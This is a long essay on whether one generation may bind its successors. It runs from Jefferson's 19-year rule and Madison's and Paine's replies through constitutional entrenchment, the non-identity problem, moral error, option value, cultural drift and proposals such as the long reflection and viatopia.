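Jefferson accepted that heirs often have to pay a dead man's debts, but he said that this obligation comes from the law of their society. He held that no such law stands above two successive generations, which are like two independent nations. He imagined that Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled all the rents of France. He argued that the French of 1789 would not have to hand over their country and leave, because their rights to the soil came from nature rather than from their predecessors.

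To work out when laws and debts should lapse, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members were all born on the same day, came of age at 21 and died at 55. At 21 they could make commitments for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he looked for a single term that would apply at any time. He chose the number of years after which most of the adults alive when a society made a commitment would be dead.

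Jefferson took a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gave the ages at 23,994 deaths, and imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and died at those ages. It would always contain 348,417 people over 21. Another transcription, *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, gives the number of people turning 21 each year as 10,675. Since the number of adults stays the same, 10,675 adults must also die each year. If these deaths were all among the adults alive at the start, half of that group would be dead in about 16 years. It takes longer because some of the people who die will have turned 21 after the start. Jefferson's answer was 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years.

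The term under Jefferson's rule depends on how long people live. If adults entered the population at 20, left it at 80 and were spread evenly over the ages between, half of them would be gone after 30 years. Jefferson's choice of a majority as the threshold is harder to justify than his arithmetic. Ten years after a vote in his society, more than a quarter of the adults would have been too young to take part in it, but his rule would still bind them to the result.

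Jefferson thought the power to repeal laws was no substitute for having them expire, because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture public bodies, and bribery corrupts them. A law that stays in force until it is repealed can therefore survive even when most people oppose it. He later asked for less, proposing in an 1816 letter to Samuel Kercheval that the constitution provide for its own revision every 19 or 20 years. In that letter he also denied being an advocate of frequent and untried changes.

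Jefferson believed that nobody had raised his question before, but Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls his premise an important cliché of the time.

### Madison's reply

Madison answered in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* on 4 February 1790. He thought Jefferson's idea was a great one but doubted that it suited human affairs, and he considered constitutions, debts and ordinary laws separately.

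A constitution that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that people give to old institutions. Each deadline would encourage factions that might not otherwise exist, and if they failed to agree, the country would have no government.

On debts, Madison replied that nature gave the living the earth only in its natural state. The dead have improved it since, he argued, and people who benefit from the improvements owe something in return. The United States had borrowed heavily to win its independence, largely for the benefit of people not yet born, and 19 years might be too short to repay such a debt. Suppose a town borrows money to build a sea wall that will last 60 years. Under Jefferson's rule, the residents of the first 19 years would have to pay for all of it, so they might not build it.

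Madison's rule was that successors should not inherit debts greater than the benefits they inherit. If the wall is worth 70 to later residents, they may fairly inherit up to 70 of the debt. He conceded that few of the burdens nations had passed on would meet this standard. The rule is also hard to apply to values. To decide whether an inherited religion's benefits outweighed its burdens, people would have to use the values they grew up with, many of which may have come from that religion.

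Most property rights depend on ordinary laws. Madison argued that if these laws all lapsed together, owners would have to fight for their renewal, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached. Jefferson had complained that factions and delays prevent the repeal of bad laws. Madison replied that they could equally prevent the renewal of good ones, and that the result could be anarchy.

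Madison's solution was tacit assent, which treats people as agreeing to established laws unless they object. He argued that Jefferson needed it too, because a majority may bind a minority only if everyone has accepted majority rule, and people who come of age later never expressly accepted it. Without tacit assent, society would need fresh agreement whenever somebody turned 21, not just every 19 years.

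Silence is better evidence of agreement when speaking up could change something. A woman who could campaign to repeal a law but doesn't may well accept it. Her silence is much weaker evidence of acceptance if no legal process could remove the law.

### Burke and Paine

After King James II fled in 1688, the English Parliament promised obedience to William and Mary on behalf of the people, "their heirs and posterities for ever". A century later, the politician Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* that even if the English had once had a right to choose their kings, with this promise they had given it up for all their descendants.

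Edmund Burke compared the state to a family estate that each holder has for life and may not sell or ruin. He called society a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, because its aims, including science, art and virtue, take many generations to achieve. He also thought people need some continuity to bring up children. If standards changed constantly, a teacher could spend years forming a pupil's character and then find that nobody respected the result.

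Burke wrote that a state needs some means of change to preserve itself, and he wanted people to repair the faulty parts and keep the rest.

Paine, in *The Rights of Man*, replied that the Parliament of 1688 could bind itself and the people it represented but nobody else. English law did not let a parent, or even Parliament, control the personal freedom of anyone over 21, so the Parliament of 1688 could hardly control people a century later. Yet Paine did not want old laws to lapse. He thought the living consent to them by leaving them in force when they could repeal them. They cannot consent in this way to a clause meant to last for ever, because it does not allow them to repeal it.

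Paine therefore agreed with Madison about ordinary laws, and Paine's objection to permanent ones is convincing. Burke's comparison even supports it. If no generation is the sole owner of the state, the generation of 1688 wasn't either and had no more right than its successors to settle the crown for ever. But Burke also saw that the living can leave their successors very little to choose from without passing any permanent law, a danger that Paine's principle doesn't address.

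### Binding oneself and binding others

Lawyers call the influence of past lawmakers "the dead hand." Pettys, in *Can the People Be Trusted?*, asks why a constitution's past meanings should outrank those that most Americans would give its text today. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can be compatible with a framework ratified two centuries ago.

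Stephen Holmes argues that some fixed rules make self-government possible. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, explains that people can't act as a group until they have a way of making decisions. Suppose 55 of a town's 100 voters want a bridge and the other 45 say it needs 60 votes. They could vote on which threshold to use, but they would first have to agree on a threshold for that vote. Founders who settle the procedure enable later generations to make group decisions they otherwise couldn't. St. John, in *Passions and Constraint*, a review of a later book by Holmes, notes that Holmes defends limits on majorities as instruments of democracy, whereas other liberals base them on individual rights.

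Jefferson's plan needs a fixed rule too. If a constitution made all laws lapse after 19 years, that rule would also lapse after 19 years, unless the founders could bind their successors to keep it.

Holmes's argument shows that people need some settled procedure at any given time, but not that the founders' procedure was the right one or that it should be very hard to replace. A town, for example, can use a 50% threshold this year to adopt a 60% threshold for next year.

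Another defence treats a constitution as precommitment, meaning that people deliberately limit what they can do later. Jon Elster made a story from Homer the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas. Similarly, a calm society might use a constitution to protect free speech against a future panic.

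The philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubted that a constitution is like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Ulysses knows that he will be out of his mind later, but a later majority may simply disagree with an earlier one, which is no reason to think it less rational. Panics also pass quickly, so a rule that delays decisions would be enough to guard against them. And Ulysses gives his crew exact orders, whereas judges have to decide for themselves what a phrase like "equal protection" requires.

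Elster later had doubts, and in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he quoted the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics try to bind others, not themselves. For example, a party that expects to lose power may entrench its policies against its opponents. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) examines the traditional claim that precommitment is a calm decision made to prevent heated ones. Constitutions often follow wars and revolutions, so the founders may be less calm than their successors.

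János Kis accepts that a society is unlike Ulysses but still defends precommitment. He argues that even people who never expect to lose their reason may bind themselves to one procedure because they think it reaches correct decisions more often than another. He adds that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, which Waldron supports, because representatives are a small minority and don't follow exact instructions from voters.

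This is a better argument than the one from Ulysses, but it gives the founders little authority of their own. If people in 1950 thought that judicial review led to better decisions, they had a reason to adopt it, but their opinion gives people in 2050 no reason to keep it if there is by then good evidence that it leads to worse ones. The young Russian nobleman who bound himself to give away his land at least shared memories with the landowner he became, whereas founders share none with people born a century after them.

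### A clause nobody may amend

Entrenchment makes a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law, and in some countries it makes repeal legally impossible. For example, Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, forbids any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, the division of the country into states, or the states' basic role in making federal laws.

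The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution wanted to ensure that nobody could again abolish democracy while claiming to follow the constitution. They remembered that in March 1933 the German parliament had given Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. The measure won the necessary two-thirds majority while stormtroopers filled the building and the authorities kept the communist deputies out.

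By Jefferson's reckoning, the Basic Law expired in 1968. Paine would consider most of it still valid, because Germans can amend it and choose not to, but he would consider Article 79(3) void. Germans may be able to remove that article through Article 146, which provides that the Basic Law will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. In 2009 the Constitutional Court left open whether some of the protected principles would bind even the people drafting that constitution.

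The clause is easiest to defend where it protects democracy. A majority that abolished elections in 2050 would take the vote from people born in 2060, who would have no lawful way to revise anything. Paine held that every generation must be as free as those before it. A rule that stops one generation from disenfranchising the next serves that principle, even though it limits what the earlier generation can do.

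This defence does not cover the clause's protection of the states, which imposes the founders' preference about how to govern. France governs itself democratically without federal states. If nearly all Germans came to prefer a single central government, the clause would stop them from creating one by amendment, even though their children could still vote to restore the states.

Few constitutions last long enough to bind many later generations. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that national constitutions written since 1789 have typically lasted about 19 years. The match with Jefferson's figure is a coincidence. His was the longest a law should last, based on when the people who adopted it would die, while theirs describes how long constitutions have survived coups, revolutions, defeats in war and ordinary politics.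 A coup that ends a constitution after 19 years does not give a new generation the choice Jefferson wanted it to have.

Elkins and his colleagues also found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are reasonably easy to amend. An unamendable clause may shorten a constitution's life, because people who can't change a rule legally have more reason to discard the whole document. Germany's constitution has some unamendable clauses but has lasted since 1949, perhaps partly because Germans can change most of the rest and have done so dozens of times.

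### Teaching people to like plastic trees

The strongest objection to this debate is that every generation shapes its successors' values anyway. Suppose a country adopted Jefferson's plan, so that all its laws lapsed every 19 years. The new adults would vote on each law, but they would have grown up in homes, schools and cities that their elders had made. They might freely re-enact nearly all the laws because they had learned to like them.

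Martin Krieger considered the same kind of influence in *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* (1973). Around that time, officials in Los Angeles installed more than 900 plastic trees and plants along a boulevard where the soil was too shallow for real ones. Krieger argued that people learn what to count as beautiful or natural, and that advertising and education could teach them to enjoy artificial surroundings. He thought society could then spend less on preserving rare places and more on people in need. If a generation taught this way were happy with plastic trees, it would be hard to say what it had lost.

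Clark (2020), in *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice*, quotes the philosopher Brian Barry's reply that people might learn to enjoy artificial grass, plastic trees and electronic birds, but that something horrible would have happened to them if they didn't miss the real ones. Their contentment would be weak evidence that nothing had been lost, because it would be an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to what is available.

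Barry's reply relies on a view about which lives are good, and many liberal philosophers want justice to be neutral between such views. John Rawls, for example, measured people's shares by goods that are useful for almost any plan of life, such as income and liberty, whereas forests are useful for only some plans. Britta Clark imagines a world where technology meets everyone's biological needs, institutions are otherwise fair and people have plenty of other things to do. Rawls's theory seems to imply that nobody there has suffered an injustice.

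Clark argues that neutrality should lead to the opposite conclusion. Neutrality is meant to let people design their own lives, and some lives are impossible without particular natural places or species. She describes a town with a 100-acre forest. The residents vote to give up one acre for a basketball factory, another a year later for a museum, and so on until 50 acres remain. Each vote is fair but hard to reverse, because nobody is likely to tear down the factory and replant. People who grow up with 50 acres will regard 50 as normal, so the votes change both what they can choose and what they want.

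In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis worried about more deliberate influence. He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others, much of it over their descendants. Each generation limits its predecessors' power by changing what they left and rebelling against their traditions. But if one generation learned to shape its children's minds exactly as it wished, later people would be weaker than their ancestors, however advanced their machines. The twin studies suggest that parents are still far from able to do this.

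### People who would otherwise never have lived

People who complain about an earlier generation usually mean that it made somebody worse off. Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* that this is hard to claim about people in the distant future. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies affect who meets whom and when people have children, so after a century or two these policies will have changed who exists.

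In one of Parfit's examples, a country decides to use up its resources. Living standards rise slightly for two or three centuries and then stay much lower for a long time. The people born in the poorer period still have lives worth living, and they would never have been born under a more careful policy. The decision therefore seems to have harmed none of them, although it looks plainly wrong. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

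It also affects complaints about values. Suppose a government makes every school teach children to worship the state, and people two hundred years later wish it hadn't. They can't say they would have had better values under another policy, because other people would have been alive instead.

Parfit's response was to compare outcomes without asking who is in them. If the same number of people would live in either outcome, the one whose people are worse off is worse. This works better for the resources example than for the schools example. The state-worshippers might consider their lives excellent, so anyone who calls their world worse must choose which values to judge it by.

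Another response is that people can be wronged without being worse off than they would have been. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child only because a rich man has paid them for a slave. The child's life is worth living, but the couple have clearly wronged it. Paine's objection is similar. He denied that the dead have authority over the living, and the dead don't gain that authority by being the reason the living exist.

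The problem also hardly applies to people who are already alive. A government that changes its schools next year will mostly teach children already born, and they can complain of harm in the usual way. Each generation passes values to its children, so a policy that will shape people in two hundred years generally has to shape living children first.

### Between shaping and binding

Nobody can bring up children without influencing what they value, so a rule against all influence would be useless. Several narrower rules are possible.

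Lewis compared traditional teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the new kind to a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. Unlike a traditional teacher, the manipulator does not himself accept the values he passes on. This distinction explains what is wrong with a government that teaches loyalty it doesn't feel, but it wrongly clears sincere fanatics, even if they burn every book that contradicts their beliefs.

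Another proposal is to leave people able to revise what they were taught. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg argued that adults should not close off choices that belong to the person the child will become. He discussed a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade, at about 14. The children could still leave the community as adults, but they would be poorly prepared to become doctors or engineers. But if the state gave every Amish child a long modern education, so many might leave that later children could no longer choose an Amish life.

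Clark proposes keeping a range of ways of life available. This covers cases that Feinberg's approach misses, because well-educated people who are free to change their minds still can't visit a forest that no longer exists. But nobody can keep every way of life going. Clark points out that people today have no claim to live as samurai, and some ways of life, such as slave-owning, should disappear. Someone has to choose which ones to keep, and will use present values to choose.

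In *Environmental Ethics and Our Moral Relationship to Future Generations*, Gaba argues that people should act on their own idea of a good life for their successors instead of guessing what those successors will prefer. He also argues that future generations raise a distinct moral question only when an act is irreversible and its effects reach more than two generations ahead. Building on a beach, for example, does not raise this question if descendants could clear the buildings and restore the beach within a reasonable time, because they could still act on their own values.

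Reversibility seems the best of these tests, and Jefferson's remarks on repeal suggest how to apply it. He cared about whether people could get rid of a law in practice, not just whether they had a legal right to. The same question applies to forests, schools and customs. By this standard, a curriculum that nobody dares to question may bind people more tightly than Germany's clause about its states, which Germans can criticise and might escape through a new constitution. Shaping and binding then differ only in degree, according to how hard it would be for later people to undo what their predecessors did. Since any generation may be mistaken about values, it has a reason to keep its decisions easy to undo.

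The test does not settle what to do about people who would use their freedom to take it away from later generations. Suppose one generation teaches its children to question everything, and the children grow up to prefer certainty. They can then teach their own children only obedience, and those children will find it much harder to change course. The first generation could prevent this only by binding the second.

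## Moral error, option value and the risk of value drift

The more likely a generation is to be wrong, the more reason it has to make sacrifices to keep its decisions easy to undo. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that present-day Western societies are probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which much of society shares responsibility. American slavery qualifies, since responsibility extended beyond slave owners to other Americans who bought what slaves produced.

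### Wrongs that a society does not notice

Williams argues mainly by induction from history. Nearly every past society oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, exploited foreigners or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely believed they were acting well. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Like them, we can see how far our values have improved but not how far they still have to go. Williams expects that the first generation to get everything right will have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

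He also argues from the number of ways a society could go wrong. Suppose someone is 95% sure of each of 15 practices, such as killing animals for food or imprisoning so many people, that it is not a catastrophe. If the 15 questions are independent, the chance that none of the practices is a catastrophe is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Some possible errors exclude each other; for example, a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded one another, the chance of avoiding every one would fall to 1 − 15 × 0.05 = 25%. But if all 15 judgments depended on a single principle, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would be 95%.

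The induction judges the past by today's values. If those values are right, most earlier societies were badly wrong, and if they are wrong, we are making the kind of mistake Williams suspects. The argument therefore doesn't require today's values to be right, though it may look circular. One could reject it by denying that moral views can be mistaken at all. A commenter on a LessWrong post also called *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* does this, arguing that people may condemn us in a hundred years but that there is no one true frame of reference. Williams assumes moral realism, though anti-realists who think people can be mistaken by their own standards could accept a weaker version of his argument.

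History is also weaker evidence of an unnoticed moral catastrophe than it seems. Societies copied one another's laws and customs, so a hundred slave-owning societies amount to fewer than a hundred independent cases. Some people did recognise the wrong, such as Bishop Gregory of Nyssa, who condemned slave-owning in the fourth century. Societies with elections, universities and a free press may find their errors sooner, although the United States had all three under segregation. These points make an unnoticed catastrophe less likely, but still too likely to ignore.

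Williams doubts that people can insure against each possible error separately. A country that fights fewer foreign wars may avoid unjust bloodshed but abandon people to tyrants. And nobody can take precautions against an error nobody has thought of. He therefore recommends faster intellectual progress, to find mistakes sooner, and a flexible society, to correct them quickly. He suggests that governments save money for moral emergencies, avoid building towns that only cars can serve, and write expiry dates into laws. He cites the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861, as an example of what to avoid. If enough states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject.

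However, if nearly every society goes badly wrong, our successors' society probably will too. Williams's induction therefore gives us a reason to doubt our own values, but not to assume that later ones will be better.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a way to calculate what flexibility is worth. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore. The OECD describes the resulting idea, quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only if people are uncertain and can learn more by waiting, but it doesn't depend on their disliking risk. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) extends the reasoning to uncertainty about what people will prefer in future, and finds that this uncertainty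 can be a powerful reason for conservation.

Suppose a society can either make a rule permanent or leave it open to revision. To use invented numbers, there is a 70% chance that later people will rightly endorse the rule and a 30% chance that they will rightly reject it.

| | Now | Later, if the rule is good (70%) | Later, if the rule is bad (30%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | 10 | 10 | −20 | 10 + 7 − 6 = 11 |
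| Revisable rule | 8 | 10 | 0, because people drop it | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 |

The revisable rule is worth 2 less at first, perhaps because people rely on it less when they make plans. But it removes a 30% chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 6, so its expected value is 4 higher overall.

This assumes that later people never make a mistake. If they wrongly drop a good rule with probability r, they lose 10 in those cases, and the revisable rule is worth 15 − 7r. It loses its advantage when r reaches 4/7, or about 0.57. If they also keep a bad rule with probability k, the revisable rule is worth 15 − 7r − 6k. People who decided by tossing a coin would have an r and a k of 0.5, which gives 8.5, so the permanent rule would be better. Being able to change a rule is valuable only if later people judge rules reasonably well.

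Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, makes the related point that the option value in a development decision can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. He also found that some of the standard conclusions change when people can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing. Rules can also vary by degree. Suppose r is 0.6 and k is 0 under simple majority voting, while a two-thirds requirement reduces r to 0.2 but raises k to 0.3. The simple majority gives 10.8 and the two-thirds requirement gives 11.8, which is also better than permanence.

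### Too little selection, or too much

Hanson's theory of cultural drift is a reason to think r might be high. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that humans owe their success to copying one another, and that natural selection among cultures used to keep the copied behaviour useful. Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and neighbours soon replaced any that adopted harmful customs. Since then, according to Hanson, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single elite world culture. Cultures now rarely die out, thanks to peace and wealth, and activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Technology and business practices still evolve well because individuals can easily try alternatives. Shared norms are harder to vary, so Hanson expects them to become steadily less adaptive.

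His clearest example is falling fertility. He predicts that world population and innovation will decline, and that insular religious groups such as the Amish, who double every 20 years, will dominate within a few centuries. This forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. A group of 400,000 that doubled every 20 years would number about 13 billion after 300 years. If more of its children left, so that it doubled every 40 years, it would number about 72 million.

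In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a blogger who had interviewed Hanson doubts that innovation would collapse. The economist Charles Jones, whose model links innovation to population, said his results were not a forecast. The anthropologist Robert Boyd thinks scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going but doubts that it will arrive in time. That doubt is hard to maintain given how fast AI has advanced.

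*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises the more basic question of whose standard makes drift bad. If the Amish replaced today's liberal societies, selection would be working as it should. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their culture that would disappear with it, so they have reason to prevent its fall, as Romans who liked their culture did. He also thinks the fall of a global culture would do widespread damage. But his first point relies on present values, which Williams gives us reason to doubt.

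Hanson's theory suggests that societies will drop rules that help them survive, but those rules are not always good. He thinks people are returning to the habits of foragers, with more democracy and leisure and less war and domination, and most people would call these changes improvements. If norms have been drifting for over a century, making today's values permanent would also preserve the results of that drift.

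Nick Bostrom had the opposite worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined digital minds that can copy themselves and compete for resources. Those that gave up play, art and friendship to spend all their time working would earn more and make more copies. Some might replace the conscious parts of their minds with more efficient unconscious ones. The world could end up full of productive activity that nobody enjoyed, without anyone having wanted this.

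A small difference in growth rates could change which values dominate a population without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 99% of a population values leisure and grows by 1% a year, while the other 1% cares only about work and grows by 2%. The groups would be equal in size after about 470 years, and after another 470 the workers would make up 99%. Bostrom thought that preventing this outcome might require an authority able to coordinate the whole world, though he did not predict that it would happen. Dropping a good rule would also do more harm if competition replaced it with something terrible. If the replacement were worth −20 instead of 0, the revisable rule in the illustration would be worth 15 − 21r and would lose its advantage once r reached only about 0.19.

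Competition does not always reward the worst values. Groups whose members trust one another can trade and defend themselves more easily, and rich groups can afford leisure if their rivals can't dispossess them. But selection can do great harm. Hanson's remedies include dividing the world into insular groups and even reviving poverty, war and disease, though he admits the consequences would be severe. In a passage quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill says that faster growth or higher fertility does not make a society morally superior, and that moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far.

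### Evidence of moral progress

The past offers some evidence of how well people revise their values. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800, and the last country to abolish it, Mauritania, did so in 1981. Manuel Eisner's *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003) estimates that homicide rates in Western Europe fell from typically more than 20 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about 1 by the mid-twentieth century. But twentieth-century governments killed tens of millions of civilians, and people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, roughly ten times as many as in 1961.

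These figures show changes in law and behaviour, which may have causes other than better values. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, thinks humanity has made moral progress but calls it mysterious. One reader replied that it is not mysterious, because cameras make it rewarding to be kind in public and machines do the work that the rich once wanted slaves to do. The same reader considers most of the improvement fake, citing the treatment of animals. If incentives explain most of the improvement, it could reverse when they change.

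Another difficulty with judging progress by present values is that even a society whose values had changed at random would see progress when it looked back, because it would be judging by the values it ended up with. Better evidence comes from changes that people supported by appealing to principles their opponents already accepted, as many abolitionists did. The evidence is also stronger if people who have lived under both arrangements don't want to go back. Hardly any country that gave women the vote has later voted to take it away. This evidence suggests that societies open to criticism have dropped more bad rules than good ones in the last two centuries, but it is not enough to estimate r.

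### A long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from destruction, then take a long time to work out what it values, and only then take bold steps that it can't reverse. He called the middle stage the long reflection. MacAskill has described it as a stable period in which people debate what the best society would be before they lock in values or spread to other stars. Suggested lengths range from centuries to millions of years. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a description that mentions tens of thousands.

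The proposal is an option-value argument on a very large scale. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10,000 years would use up 0.001% of that time. A 0.01% improvement in the remaining time would outweigh that loss about ten times over. This assumes that people would survive the delay, learn something from it and be able to end it.

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Hanson disputes that such a pause is possible. Many small choices, such as where people live and what they buy, add up within decades to changes that nobody could reverse without unacceptable losses. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require a world government. People would also get used to a static world, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Stocker adds that humanity could hardly make itself safe without momentous, irreversible political decisions,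 the kind the pause was meant to postpone. *Long reflection*, an entry on the EA Forum, concludes that it may make little sense to treat safety and reflection as separate stages.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress during the pause could also weaken people's rationality and their ability to make moral progress. People learned much of what they know about democracy, for example, by trying it. A society that discussed new ways of living without trying them might gain little new evidence about how well they work.

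Ord answered some of these objections in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He said that he and MacAskill had proposed delaying only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligent AI or settling the galaxy, rather than banning all change. The delay would last until people knew the risk was low or unavoidable. He also would not set up a formal procedure, because philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over three thousand years without one. This narrower proposal avoids much of Hanson's objection, but somebody would still have to decide which technologies count as radical and stop every country from developing them.

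Dai thinks time to reflect is not enough, because people are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and care more about status than they admit. He proposes a "long self-correction" to fix these flaws before anyone builds extremely powerful technologies. Ord sees this as part of the long reflection. They disagree more about whether correction or security should come first, since Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until the correction is largely finished. Until then, humanity might stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence, or settle on mistaken values that it could no longer escape.

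MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, "viatopia". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses the term for a society that is on track for a near-best future but hasn't decided what that future is. It compares such a society to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to see the terrain before choosing a direction. The society would be rich, knowledgeable and safe from catastrophe, and would preserve a wide range of possible futures. Unlike the long reflection as first proposed, viatopia doesn't require a pause, but it must be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements that keep its choices open.

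### Which rules should last

MacAskill's lock-in paradox, that people must lock in some institutions to keep values open to change, arises even if a constitution declares that every rule can be revised. If the declaration itself can be revised, a majority can repeal it and then make its own values permanent, and if it can't, the constitution contains one permanent rule.

The best candidates for lasting protection seem to be the rules people need to correct their other mistakes, because losing those rules can do the most harm. If one generation wrongly abolishes a good tax and the next restores it, the loss is 10 in the illustration's units. If it abolishes elections and no later generation manages to restore them, the loss over ten generations is 100.

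| Candidate | What it keeps open | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Regular elections in which all adults can vote | Replacing rulers and repealing laws | Majorities can still choose badly |
| Freedom to speak and organise | Criticism of accepted values | Someone has to decide where the freedom ends |
| Expiry dates for laws | Escape from laws that few people still want | Good laws can lapse too |
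| Limits on irreversible acts | Choices that nobody has considered yet | Other countries may not comply |
| Many independent societies | Rival values and ways of life | Some may mistreat their own members |

Elections and free speech have the strongest claim, because each helps people recover the other and much else. John Stuart Mill defended free speech in *On Liberty* (1859) by arguing, much as Williams does, that every age has held opinions that later ages thought false, so ours probably does too. Expiry dates are useful for policies whose effects people are still learning about, but a society that can repeal laws easily can do without them.

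Limits on irreversible acts matter most when a few people could decide a question for everyone. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale settlement of space and restricting claims to its resources, because a country or company that got there first might outgrow all the others without a war. These limits could be temporary, and Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. An agreement that lapsed after thirty years unless its members renewed it would give them time to learn without binding later generations, but a country that wanted to seize those resources could wait for the expiry date.

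Independent societies would preserve variety that elections within one country can't, and both Hanson and MacAskill want more cultural experiments. But a world that protected every society from outside interference would also protect those that kept slaves or stopped their members from leaving. A right to leave would help, although children can't easily use it.

Some of viatopia's other conditions are too vague to entrench. For example, Forethought wants societies to organise their deliberations so that better arguments win over time. Officials with permanent power to enforce this would have to use their own values to decide which arguments were better. The list of lasting rules should probably be short, because each extra rule gives those who interpret it another way to impose what they already believe.

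A rule can also survive in law while people ignore it. Since 1870, the Fifteenth Amendment has forbidden American states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Southern states evaded it with literacy tests, poll taxes and violence, and in Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Because the amendment was still law, campaigners could appeal to it, and Congress relied on it to pass the Voting Rights Act in 1965.
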